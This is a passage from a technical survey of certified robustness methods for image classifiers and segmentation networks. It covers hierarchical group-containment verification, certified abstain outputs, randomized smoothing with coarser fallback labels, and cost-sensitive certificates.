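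No later paper seems to have repeated the relaxed measurements. Hu and colleagues report only standard certified accuracy, although Fredrikson is an author of both papers, and Brau and colleagues explain the rejection output only for a single label. So it is unclear how much the relaxed criteria would still add. At a radius of 36/255, they have less room to improve the results than before. The LipNeXt model with 44.1% certified accuracy classifies 57.4% of unaltered images correctly, a gap of 13 points, compared with 19 points for the standard network of 2021. At three times the radius, its certified accuracy falls to 22.2% and the gap grows to 35 points, so a looser criterion could help more there.

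## Proving that a prediction stays inside its group

Affinity robustness requires a whole set of classes to keep the highest scores, so it rejects some inputs whose prediction never leaves the permitted group. To certify those inputs too, a tool has to prove directly that the prediction stays inside the group. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, do this for a hierarchy of groups, from exact labels up to broad categories. They call the problem Abstract DNN-Verification (DNN stands for deep neural network).

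### From score intervals to possible labels

The method starts with interval bound propagation. The tool describes the perturbation ball by one interval for each input coordinate, then propagates these intervals through the network layer by layer to compute an interval for each class's score. This interval is usually wider than the range of scores the class can reach.

Marzari and colleagues then work out which labels could come first by removing any class whose upper bound is no higher than another class's lower bound. In one of their examples, five classes have the intervals [−3.6, 3.2], [3.5, 15.5], [3.4, 6.7], [−11, −0.5] and [3.2, 18.2]. The second class always scores at least 3.5, which the first and fourth never reach, so the possible labels are the second, third and fifth. A careful implementation would remove a class only if its upper bound is strictly lower, because otherwise two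 classes with the same constant score would eliminate each other.

The main example is a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered photograph, the score of "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and that of "yield" between 2 and 4. These intervals overlap, so the tool can't determine which label scores higher, and local robustness remains undecided. But "yield" never scores below 2, so the tool can rule out any sign whose score stays under 2. If every other sign, including the speed limits, stays under 2, only "stop" and "yield" are left. Both belong to the group "critical safety signs", so the tool has proved that the prediction stays inside that group without determining which of the two scores higher.

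### What "abstract safe" means

A hierarchy is a collection of sets of labels, one of which is the set of all labels. The tool looks for the smallest set in the hierarchy that contains every label the network might predict on this ball. The intersection of any two sets in the hierarchy must also belong to it, since otherwise there might be no single smallest set. If the tool finds a set smaller than the set of all labels, the network is *abstract safe* on this ball; otherwise, the tool has proved nothing. Marzari and colleagues reserve the word "safe" for the strictest level.

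They demonstrate the levels on a toy network with three inputs and five outputs. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unacceptable. When the first two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the third from 0.8 to 1, the possible outputs are 2 and 5, so the network is safe. If the third input can fall to 0, output 1 also becomes possible, and the network is only abstract safe. A search of the whole region confirmed that the network chooses output 1 in a small part of it, so this result was not a false alarm from the intervals. An engineer can vary the input ranges to see which inputs matter most. Raising the upper limit of the first input to 1.8 also reduces the result to abstract safe, but raising the second input's limit to 1.8 leaves the network safe.

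The definition doesn't depend on the true label. The reference input is in the ball, so its predicted label is always among the possible labels. If that prediction is correct, the group contains the true label. But if the network misclassifies a truck as a cat and the possible labels are "cat" and "dog", the result still counts as abstract safe.

### The earlier notion of coherence

Marzari and colleagues take the idea of tolerable errors from *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, 2024), which uses an abstraction, a deliberately coarser view of the output, to describe the error an analyst is willing to accept. That paper applies the idea to image classifiers and to security policies for programs. As Marzari and colleagues restate it, a classifier satisfies *coherence* if, for each input under study, the labels it predicts on all perturbed versions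 fit into one set of the hierarchy other than the set of all labels. For one reference input and one group, coherence is group containment.

The new notion of *abstract coherence* replaces the labels that the network predicts with those that the intervals allow. The allowed labels include all the predicted ones, so abstract coherence implies coherence. The converse does not hold, because the intervals may be so wide that they allow labels the network never predicts. Engineers want coherence, which a tool can prove by checking abstract coherence.

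Marzari and colleagues also argue that coherence can miss unsafe behaviour, but their example doesn't support this. They test coherence only on inputs whose two coordinates are equal, where the safe class always scores highest, but they test abstract coherence on the whole square from 0 to 1. In the square, they find the input (0.2808, 0.0508), at which the unacceptable class scores 0.4368 and the safe one 0.4287. The network really produces these scores, so coherence fails on the square too, and the two tests disagree because they cover different inputs.

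### How hard the problem is

Marzari and colleagues state that Abstract DNN-Verification is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as ordinary verification, which is the special case with only one level of safety. To show that it is no harder, they argue that one can quickly check a proposed solution by propagating the intervals, listing the possible labels and comparing them with the hierarchy. But once the method of propagation is fixed, these steps answer the question in polynomial time without a proposed solution.

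Deciding whether the possible labels from one round of intervals fit into a group is easy, but a complete verifier has to decide whether the network's actual predictions do, which is hard. A tolerant hierarchy therefore doesn't remove the exponential worst case. It may still make typical cases easier, which experiments could test.

### A robot that follows a person

The first experiment uses Habitat, a simulator of indoor environments, where a robot has to follow a person without colliding with them. The controller is a publicly released network that receives images from depth cameras and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Both speeds are continuous, so Marzari and colleagues divide them into velocity classes before defining a hierarchy.

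They chose three dangerous situations and set strict and relaxed limits for each. For example, when the person walks towards the robot, the strict limits require it to reverse at a speed of at least 0.4 with almost no turning, while the relaxed limits allow any amount of turning. They then altered the camera images in three ways. A light patch brightens a 16-by-16-pixel square by any amount up to pure white, noise changes every input by up to 0.08, and a sensor fault turns each pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel square black with probability 0.3.

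| Situation | Light patch | Noise | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches from the front | Abstract safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe |
| Person walks away | Safe | Abstract safe | Abstract safe |
| Person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In the first situation, a verifier with only the strict limits would report three identical failures. The relaxed level shows that the sensor fault is worse than the other two. This ranking applies to the chosen settings, since each attack is tested at a single strength and a larger light patch might do as much damage as the sensor fault. The sensor results are also narrower than the others, because each covers only one fixed image with randomly chosen black pixels, not other patterns of broken pixels.

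### Fifty images at three levels

For the second experiment, Marzari and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The strictest of the three levels requires the exact label. The middle level has four categories: mammals, other animals, land vehicles, and ships and aeroplanes. The loosest level only separates animals from vehicles. The radius is the largest change allowed in any coordinate, and the "Proved" column counts both safe and abstract safe results.

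| Radius | Level | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Exact label | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Four categories | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Animal or vehicle | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | Exact label | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | Four categories | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | Animal or vehicle | 45 | 1 | 4 |

At the larger radius, the verifier did not prove the exact label for 23 images, but it proved the loosest level for 18 of them. Timeouts fell from 12 to 4, which supports the claim that looser levels can save computing time. They could have increased computing time instead, because a property that holds can take longer to settle than one that fails. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover the whole ball.

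### The analyst chooses the groups

The strength of this property depends on how the designer groups the classes. Marzari and colleagues put "horse" among both the mammals and the land vehicles, so a network that labelled every image "horse" would never leave the right group at the loosest level, whatever the radius. Because the groups overlap, the possible labels for a photograph of a horse may include "truck" or "dog" alongside "horse", but not both. A counterexample therefore needs two altered images, one labelled "truck" and the other "dog".

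When the person approaches from behind, the robot should turn, but the relaxed limits also allow it to reverse at a speed of up to 0.4 without turning, which would take it towards the person. This doesn't affect the published results, because the robot met the strict limits in that situation under every attack. If it had met only the relaxed limits, calling it "abstract safe" would have been misleading.

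Even the group of stop and yield signs is safe only if the car stops at both. A car that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may drive into a junction. A certificate that the prediction stays inside the group permits both errors. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the system should respond to the group instead of the label, by slowing down and stopping at either sign. Containment is then enough to guarantee that the car stops.

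Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy reflects the analyst's judgement and argue that this is true of safety specifications in general. They propose learning hierarchies from data as future work. That would save effort, but data on which classes look alike doesn't show which confusions are harmless.

### Three proofs for one small classifier

The classifier from the first section has the scores *a* = *t*, *b* = −*t* and *c* = −0.2, with *t* between −0.8 and 1.0, and its prediction always stays in the group {*a*, *b*}. Separate intervals for the scores can't prove this, because they leave *c* as a possible label. A proof that relies on a single member of the group also fails, because neither *a* nor *b* beats *c* at every input.

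The third approach takes the average of *a* and *b*, which is 0 at every input and therefore always 0.2 above *c*. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one of *a* and *b* is greater than *c* at every input. This proves containment in a single step, without determining which of the two is larger.

The general rule allows unequal weights. Containment in a group *G* holds if, for every outsider *o*, there are weights *w_g* that are not negative and add up to 1, such that

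the sum over *g* in *G* of *w_g* × *s_g(x)* is greater than *s_o(x)* for every *x* in the ball.

The weights may differ between outsiders, but for each outsider they must stay the same throughout the ball. The outsiders can be treated separately because the prediction is in the group whenever the group's highest-scoring member at a given input scores higher than each outsider there. Proof by a single member is the special case in which that member has all the weight. In the example, any weight on *a* between 0.4 and 0.625 works, with the rest on *b*.

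The tool must combine the scores before it computes bounds. Averaging the two separate lower bounds, −0.8 and −1.0, gives −0.9, which is too low to prove the property. Combining the formulas first gives 0.5*t* − 0.5*t*, so *t* cancels out. This also works in a large network. Each score is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, so an average of scores is too, and the tool can compute its bounds directly.

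### When the permitted group is the right label or an alarm

Researchers developed proofs of this type for classifiers that can flag an image as altered. Tramèr (2021) found reasons to doubt most published detectors of altered images, even though detection sounds easier than correct classification. He examined 14 detectors and showed that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply a classifier that is slow but far more robust than any known.

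*Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) trains a network whose detector comes with a proof. The classifier has an extra output, "abstain", which is scored like any other class. For an image with the right label *y*, every altered version in the ball must be classified as either *y* or "abstain". The prediction must therefore stay inside a group of two, which means that at each input in the ball, no other class may score higher than the higher of the two scores.

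With two members, there is only one weight to choose, because it determines the other. The bound on the combined score is a piecewise linear function of this weight, with a bend wherever the coefficient of a hidden unit changes sign. Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the best weight exactly by sorting these points and comparing the bounds there.

The network learns the score for "abstain" from examples, unlike the rejection output in the previous section, which is selected when a bound is too loose to certify the answer. A verifier therefore has to prove that attacks can't get past the abstain output. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 16/255 in any coordinate, Sheikholeslami and colleagues could not certify 67.92% of the images, and the network made errors on 66.37% of the unaltered ones. At half the radius, the figures were 63.63% and 55.6%. The two error rates have to be read together because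 abstaining counts as a success in certification, so a network that always abstained would be certified on every image while recognising none.

### Several alarms instead of one

Different attacks may be hard to catch with a single alarm. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) give the network several abstain outputs, or alarms, so the permitted group consists of the right label and all the alarms. The older method would apply if an extra layer merged the alarms into one by taking their maximum, but each layer widens the intervals. In a small test with 400 points, the network with two separate alarms left 13 points unverified, and one with an extra layer and a single alarm left 21.

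Sorting no longer works with more than one weight to choose, so Baharlouei and colleagues search for good weights iteratively. They start with all the weight on the correct label and find the hidden values, within their intervals, that are worst for those weights. They then shift weight towards the outputs that score well at those values, and repeat. Any weights that yield a positive bound are a valid proof, so stopping the search early can lose a certificate but can't produce a false one. In the printed theorem, the final inequality is reversed, and the printed rule for updating the weights has a sign error that would move weight away from the outputs that score well. Their printed rule for β-CROWN has the correct sign.

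Adding more alarms doesn't always help. With ten alarms on CIFAR-10, the network sent almost all attacks to a few of them and did worse than with a single alarm. Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for alarms that receive too little weight on average, which made performance depend much less on the number of alarms. They report that certified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, compared with a single alarm. The gain was small in a test with actual attacks on a deeper MNIST network. The attacks succeeded on 3.91% of images instead of 4.15%, while errors on unaltered images rose from 4.74% to 4.97%.

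### What branch and bound adds

Fixed weights can't prove every true case of containment. Consider a different invented classifier, with *t* between −1 and 1 and the scores

*a* = 1 − 4 × max(0, *t*), *b* = 1 − 4 × max(0, −*t*), *c* = 0.

When *t* is negative or zero, *a* is 1, and when *t* is positive, *b* is 1, so the prediction is always in {*a*, *b*}. But no fixed weights make the weighted average of *a* and *b* exceed 0 at both *t* = 1 and *t* = −1. At *t* = 1, *a* is −3 and *b* is 1, so *a* must have less than a quarter of the weight. At *t* = −1 the scores are reversed, so *a* must have more than three quarters.

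Branch and bound solves this by splitting the ball at *t* = 0, where the two ReLUs in the formulas switch on or off. In the right half, *b* is always 1 and can have all the weight, and in the left half, *a* can have all the weight. Splitting therefore narrows the intervals and lets the proof rely on different members of the group in different places. Verifiers for several runs can also split on the differences between runs.

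Many cases need very little splitting, so splitting doesn't always explain the amount of computation. Once a tool has replaced the reachable hidden values with a box of intervals, using weighted averages loses no further precision. By a standard minimax theorem, if the group's best member beats the outsider at every point in the box, then some fixed weighted average of the members' scores does too. If the proof fails at this stage, the box contains a point where the outsider wins, and the tool has to split to find out whether the network can reach that point.

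Baharlouei and colleagues built the weights into β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, and adjusted them together with its other parameters. On the same networks, certified accuracy was 1% to 2% higher than with intervals alone.

Marzari and colleagues point out that a tolerant hierarchy can reduce the number of splits, because the tool can stop splitting a part of the ball once all its possible labels are acceptable. But the tool has to use the same group for every part. If the possible labels are "cat" and "dog" in one half and "car" and "truck" in the other, each half fits into a group, even though the ball as a whole contains both animals and vehicles. A tool that accepted any group in each half would therefore certify something weaker than containment.

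### The network that actually runs

Like other certificates, these proofs describe an idealised network, so they can miss the kind of hidden behaviour that Szász and colleagues built into an MNIST classifier. One version of the switch that triggers this behaviour adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a very large number. In exact arithmetic the result is 512, but if the computer adds the large number before the ones, rounding makes the result 0, which activates the hidden behaviour.

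Ordinary settings can change the order of operations. In one of their networks, accuracy was 98.11% when PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, processed images on a graphics processor in batches of ten, and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier detected the switch in that network, but all ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the switch with 512 ones and a switch that responds to the precision of the arithmetic. The switch with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, while the precision switch worked as intended in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

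The tested verifiers included β-CROWN, which Marzari and colleagues rely on for their CIFAR-10 results and Baharlouei and colleagues for their branch-and-bound results. A wider group does not protect against a hidden switch, because the attacker can choose any behaviour, including a label outside the group.

For a network without such a switch, the size of the margin matters. If rounding changes each score by at most δ, containment still holds in the deployed network when the weighted average exceeds every outsider's score by more than 2δ. In the running example the margin is 0.2, so each score could be wrong by almost 0.1. The condition that Baharlouei and colleagues check requires only a nonnegative margin, which leaves no room for rounding, but a tool could easily check for a larger margin.

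A reliable δ is harder to find. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed program. That is only possible if the program always computes in the same order, and programs on much parallel hardware don't. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, but they don't offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks.

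## Labelling street scenes at a coarser level when the fine label is unstable

Interval bounds and branch and bound can prove that a prediction stays inside its group, but the experiments with them used small images and networks. Randomized smoothing works on full-size photographs. It can handle groups if each label is simply replaced with the name of its group before the votes are counted, because the smoothing theorem then applies to the group names.

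### Merging labels before the vote

Suppose a network labels 40% of the noisy copies of a photograph "leopard" and 35% "jaguar", while other classes share the remaining 25%. The radius for "leopard" depends on its lead over "jaguar" and comes to only 0.07σ. If both labels count as "big cat", the group has a probability of 0.75 and everything else together has 0.25. The radius becomes

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = 0.67σ,

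about ten times as large. An attack that turns leopards into jaguars no longer matters, because the votes stay in the group.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. For a street scene, the resulting map shows which pixels belong to the road, a car or a person. The paper builds on an earlier method that certifies only exact labels and leaves many pixels without a certified label.

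### Two million labels at once

A photograph in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and nearby countries, has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so labelling it means assigning one of 19 classes to each of about 2.1 million pixels. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain why the obvious ways to certify this labelling fail. If the entire labelling is treated as a single label, a noisy copy of the image counts as agreeing only if all 2.1 million pixels agree. If each pixel is certified separately and the smallest radius is used for the image, a single unstable pixel, perhaps on the edge of a parked car, leaves the whole image with a small radius or none.

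The number of tests is also a problem. If each pixel's certificate may be wrong with probability 0.001, an image could have about 2,100 wrong certificates. To keep the probability of any error in the image below 0.001, the Bonferroni correction limits each test's error probability to about one in two billion.

SegCertify, the method of Fischer and colleagues, can leave pixels unlabelled. It uses one threshold τ, at least 1/2, for the whole image. A pixel receives a label only if a statistical test shows that the label's probability exceeds τ, and every labelled pixel has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.17. A pixel with probability 0.40 for one class and 0.35 for another gets no label.

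The correction makes the test very strict. With τ = 0.75, at least 89 of 100 noisy copies have to agree for a pixel tested alone, and at least 98 for a whole Cityscapes image under the Bonferroni correction. A pixel whose label has a true probability of 0.90 is well above the threshold but almost always fails the corrected test. More copies would help but take more computing time. Anani and colleagues used Bonferroni. Fischer and colleagues preferred the Holm correction, which tests the clearest cases first and relaxes the requirement slightly after each success.

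On 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify gave 88% of the pixels a correct, certified label at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. A conventionally trained network labelled 97% correctly, but without a certificate. The conventional network took about half a second per image, while SegCertify took 93 seconds.

The radius limits the change to the image as a whole, so a certificate for two million pixels doesn't mean that every pixel can change by the full radius at the same time.

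### Choosing a level for each pixel

Anani and colleagues found that, on pixels where SegCertify abstains, the network's prediction often varies between related classes. In COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday photographs with 171 classes, one frequent combination was dirt, grass, gravel, sand and other ground. Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, gives such pixels a coarser label when it can certify one.

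Before the algorithm runs, the designer arranges the classes in a hierarchy in which each class has at most one parent. In the Cityscapes hierarchy, for example, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

1. It runs the network on ten noisy copies of the image and averages the class probabilities that the network outputs for each pixel.
2. For each pixel, it notes the most probable class and its lead over the second. The smaller the lead, the coarser the level it chooses.
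3. It replaces the most probable class with the group that contains it at that level. This group is the candidate label.
4. It runs the network on 100 new noisy copies and counts how often the pixel's label falls in the candidate group.
5. It applies the same corrected test as before. If the count is high enough, the pixel gets the candidate label, and otherwise it gets none.

The copies in step 4 have to be new. A label that did well by chance on the first ten copies is more likely to become the candidate, and counting those copies again would make it look more stable than it is.

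As printed, the formula for step 2 chooses the coarsest eligible level, but the written explanation makes clear that it should choose the finest. With that reading, the published thresholds for Cityscapes keep a pixel's exact label when the lead exceeds 0.25 and otherwise move the pixel up one level. For COCO-Stuff, keeping the exact label requires a lead of 0.7.

Given the same noisy copies, AdaptiveCertify never abstains on a pixel that SegCertify would label, because every vote for "bus" is also a vote for "vehicle". But it may give that pixel a coarser label than necessary, since it chooses the level before it uses the 100 new copies.

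Choosing the level in advance seems avoidable. Once one has picked "bus" from the first ten copies, the possible labels form a chain from "bus" through "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". One could test the whole chain on the same 100 copies and report the narrowest label that passes. The extra tests need no further correction. Suppose "vehicle" is the broadest label in the chain whose true probability is not above τ. Then "bus" or "vehicle" can be wrongly certified only if "vehicle" passes its test, which the correction already covers. This version would label every pixel that AdaptiveCertify labels, at the same level or a finer one, with no thresholds to tune.

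### What an attacker can still change

If the probability of "vehicle" exceeds τ at the reference image, the smoothing theorem guarantees that it stays above 1/2 on every image within the radius, but not that it stays above τ. The proofs in both papers therefore establish less than the papers state, which is that the system returns the same label for a certified pixel on all these images. Suppose the probability is 0.76 at the reference image, with τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.1 could reduce it to 0.62, and the system would then abstain, so an attacker may be able to remove a certified label.

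The attacker still can't replace "vehicle" with a conflicting label, even if the system chooses new levels for the altered image. Unless one of its statistical tests errs, the system returns only labels with a probability above τ, which is at least 1/2. "Vehicle" also has more than half of the votes. Two labels that each have more than half must share some votes, which in this hierarchy happens only if one contains the other. The system can thus return "bus", "vehicle", "dynamic obstacle" or no label, but not "building".

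The certificate is useful for safety only if the rest of the system responds cautiously when the model abstains from labelling a pixel. A car that treats unlabelled pixels as free road could cause an accident.

### A certified group does not certify the fine label

The guarantee applies to the group's total probability. Suppose a group has five members with a probability of 0.12 each, and a single class outside the group has 0.40. The group wins the merged vote by 0.60 to 0.40, with a radius of 0.25σ. But in a vote among the exact classes, the outside class wins by 0.40 to 0.12, with a radius of 0.46σ. The same network on the same image supports two correct certificates, one for the group and one for a class that isn't in it.

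AdaptiveCertify would rarely report the group in this case, because it starts from the class with the highest average probability, probably the outsider, and then tests that class's own group. A threshold of τ = 0.75 also helps, because the outsiders then share less than 0.25, and one of them can lead the fine vote only if the group has at least four members.

Neither safeguard covers the rest of the ball, where the group's total may fall to just over half. In the big-cat example, an attack within the certified radius of 0.67σ could leave some networks with 0.27 for "leopard", 0.25 for "jaguar" and 0.48 for "dog". "Big cat" still wins the merged vote with 0.52, but the most frequent fine label is "dog".

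To guarantee that the fine label stays in the group, the total has to be larger. If a group of *m* classes has a total of *P*, its most frequent member has at least *P*/*m*, and no outsider has more than 1 − *P*. The fine label is therefore in the group whenever *P* exceeds *m*/(*m* + 1), which gives the radius

σ × (Φ⁻¹(*P*) − Φ⁻¹(*m*/(*m* + 1))).

For the two big cats this is 0.24σ. The same votes thus support three different statements:

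| Statement | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| The fine vote returns "leopard" | 0.07σ |
| The fine vote returns "leopard" or "jaguar" | 0.24σ |
| The merged vote returns "big cat" | 0.67σ |

The middle row is group containment for the fine vote. AdaptiveCertify certifies the statement in the last row. A planner can rely on that statement if it brakes for anything marked "vehicle", but not if it takes its labels from a separate fine map.

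The fine label can also be stable when its group does not win the merged vote. If "leopard" has 0.40 of the votes and six unrelated classes have 0.10 each, the fine vote returns "leopard" up to a radius of 0.51σ. But if no other member of its group gets any votes, the group's total is also 0.40, which is below one half, so AdaptiveCertify abstains.

### Giving less credit for vague labels

With certified accuracy as the only measure, the best strategy would be to put all 19 classes in one group called "everything". Every pixel would then have a correct and perfectly stable label that says nothing about the scene. Anani and colleagues therefore introduced *certified information gain*, which gives less credit to broader labels. A correct certified label that covers *G* of the *C* classes scores

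1 − log *G* / log *C*.

The information gain for an image is the average score of its pixels. A correct exact label scores 1, while a wrong label, an abstention, or a label that covers every class scores 0. For Cityscapes, a correct label of "human", the group that combines "person" and "rider", scores 0.76, and a correct group of six classes would score 0.39. When a method returns only exact labels, its information gain equals its certified accuracy.

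The score depends on the number of classes in the dataset. A group of six classes scores 0.65 with the 171 classes of COCO-Stuff, so the same loss of detail lowers the score less than it would in a dataset with fewer classes. The score also ignores which classes are in the group. Any two classes, even two that are dangerous to confuse, would score as much as "person" and "rider". Wrong labels and abstentions both score 0, so the score does not favour abstaining over certifying a wrong label, although a car may be able to respond safely to an abstention.

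### Abstentions and information gain on four datasets

Anani and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the first 200 images of each of four datasets. ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes but shows streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and they deliberately tested it with a network trained only on Cityscapes. PASCAL-Context has 59 classes of objects and backgrounds. The results below use 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and 0.34 for σ = 0.50. Each cell gives SegCertify first and AdaptiveCertify second.

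| Dataset | σ | Pixels without a label | Certified information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 7% → 5% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 26% → 15% | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| ACDC | 0.25 | 21% → 16% | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| ACDC | 0.50 | 26% → 18% | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.25 | 20% → 16% | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.50 | 41% → 36% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.25 | 20% → 13% | 0.58 → 0.60 |
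| COCO-Stuff | 0.50 | 45% → 32% | 0.31 → 0.35 |

The hierarchy reduces abstentions noticeably, but the information gain rises by only 0.01 to 0.04 because most pixels already had an exact certified label and the newly labelled ones receive only partial credit. Anani and colleagues report relative changes, so their 35% reduction for COCO-Stuff is a fall from 20% of the pixels to 13%.

They also chose the thresholds for the levels to maximize information gain on the first 100 test images of each dataset, half of the images used in the table. This doesn't affect the certificates, but the gains might be slightly smaller on new images, and even a small bias matters when the differences are 0.01.

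Averages over all pixels hide larger improvements for small or rare objects, because roads and buildings fill much of a street scene. If every Cityscapes class counts equally, abstentions fall from 21% to 16%. In COCO-Stuff, the share of certified "toaster" pixels rose by 65 percentage points. "Road" gained nothing, because it has no coarser group in the hierarchy. Both methods abstain more often near the borders between objects. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of pixels near a border and 5.1% elsewhere, while AdaptiveCertify abstained on 13.7% and 3.7%.

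At σ = 0.50, fewer abstentions are not clearly an improvement, because the networks were trained on images with noise of σ = 0.25 and stronger noise often made them confidently wrong. On Cityscapes, SegCertify certified the correct label for 41% of the pixels and abstained on 26%. If both figures cover the same pixels, the remaining third had a wrong certified label.

Raising τ is a better way to get a larger radius from these networks. With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95 and 500 noisy copies, the radius is 0.41, and AdaptiveCertify reached an information gain of 0.87 on Cityscapes with 9% abstentions. This setting requires more computation and an even stricter test, in which 499 of the 500 copies have to agree on a Cityscapes pixel.

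The usefulness of a coarse label depends on which classes it covers. Besides types of ground, the frequent combinations in uncertain Cityscapes pixels included "building" and "person", which the hierarchy groups under "obstacle". That label is enough for a car that only needs to know where it can't drive, but not for one that needs to predict whether the obstacle is about to step into the road.

### Faster certificates and weaker guarantees

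Later researchers have mainly tried to reduce the computation needed to certify exact labels. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a segmentation network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which let them calculate a certified radius for each pixel from the gap between its two highest scores. They then calculated how many pixels one attack can change at once. All the changes share one attack budget, ε, so the squares of the changed pixels' radii must add up to no more than ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.05, an attack of length 0.1 could change at most four of them, although it could change any one of them on its own.

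On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this network guaranteed a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify reached 83.1% in about 62 seconds, with abstentions counted as errors. At a radius of 0.17, the network guaranteed 77.3% and SegCertify 84.8%. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing gives better results when computing time is plentiful. Their guarantee was too weak to be of much use on endoscopy images of polyps, where they could show only that an attack of length 0.1 would hide no more than 61% of the polyp's pixels.

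These certificates do not use a hierarchy, but one would be easy to add. The certificate would use the gap between the top label's score and the highest score outside that label's group, instead of the gap between the two highest scores. It would then guarantee that the fine label stays in that group, which a merged vote does not guarantee.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger apparent improvement. On Cityscapes, its method left 0.06% of pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, compared with 5% for AdaptiveCertify. At a radius of 0.82, the figures were 0.08% and 28%. However, the guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random from the ball. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of them leave all the certified labels unchanged. An attacker could still search for a perturbation in the remaining 1% that changes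 a label.

Random perturbations of this length are also extremely mild. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a random perturbation of length 0.17 typically changes each value by about a sixtieth of one brightness step, so it is not surprising that almost no labels change. Hashemi and colleagues state that the two kinds of guarantee differ, and they leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work. Their method has the advantage of applying to the original network rather than to a vote.

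Falling back on a coarser label can also be useful without an attacker. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) studies classifiers that may answer with a class, its superclass or the set of all classes. The aim is to limit the average loss on new images rather than to withstand the worst perturbation of one image. The method adds up the probabilities in a superclass, as AdaptiveCertify adds up votes, but it always uses the superclass of the most probable class. The coarse answer therefore always contains the fine prediction, at least for the image being classified.

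## Excluding only the harmful confusions

Grouping classes treats a confusion the same way in both directions. If "death cap" and "field mushroom" belong to different groups, a certificate has to exclude both errors, even though a forager who mistakes a field mushroom for a death cap only misses out on edible food.

A cost matrix separates the two directions. It has a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier might return. The entry C(*j*, *k*) says how much harm results if an attacker makes the classifier label an input of class *j* as *k*. Zero means that the confusion is tolerable. For an app that identifies mushrooms, the matrix might look like this:

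| True class | Answer: death cap | Answer: destroying angel | Answer: field mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap (deadly) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroying angel (deadly) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Field mushroom (edible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful labels of class *y*, written *H*(*y*), are those with a positive entry in its row. Here *H*(death cap) contains only "field mushroom", and *H*(field mushroom) is empty. The property requires that the network assign no label from *H*(*y*) anywhere in the perturbation ball around an input of class *y*. This is a forbidden-target property whose list of forbidden labels depends on the true class. If every off-diagonal entry is positive, the network must assign the correct label throughout the ball. If only the entries between groups are positive, the property is group containment.

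### Certifying chosen pairs

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, appear to have given the first certified version. They use a method by Wong and Kolter to compute a lower bound *J*(*y*, *t*) on the worst-case margin between the true label *y* and each harmful label *t*. Where a ReLU's input might be positive or negative, the method replaces the ReLU's graph with the triangle that encloses it. Finding the smallest margin then becomes a linear program, and duality gives a lower bound on its solution without solving it exactly. If *J*(*y*, *t*) is at least zero for every *t* in *H*(*y*), no harmful label can score higher than the true one.

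An image can pass this test even if the network misclassifies it, because a harmless label may score higher than both the correct label and the harmful ones. The certified share therefore has to be read together with ordinary accuracy.

The training loss has two parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy on unaltered images. The second is a weight α times the sum, over all classes with harmful labels, of the class average of

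log(1 + the sum over *t* in *H*(*y*) of C(*y*, *t*) × exp(−*J*(*y*, *t*))).

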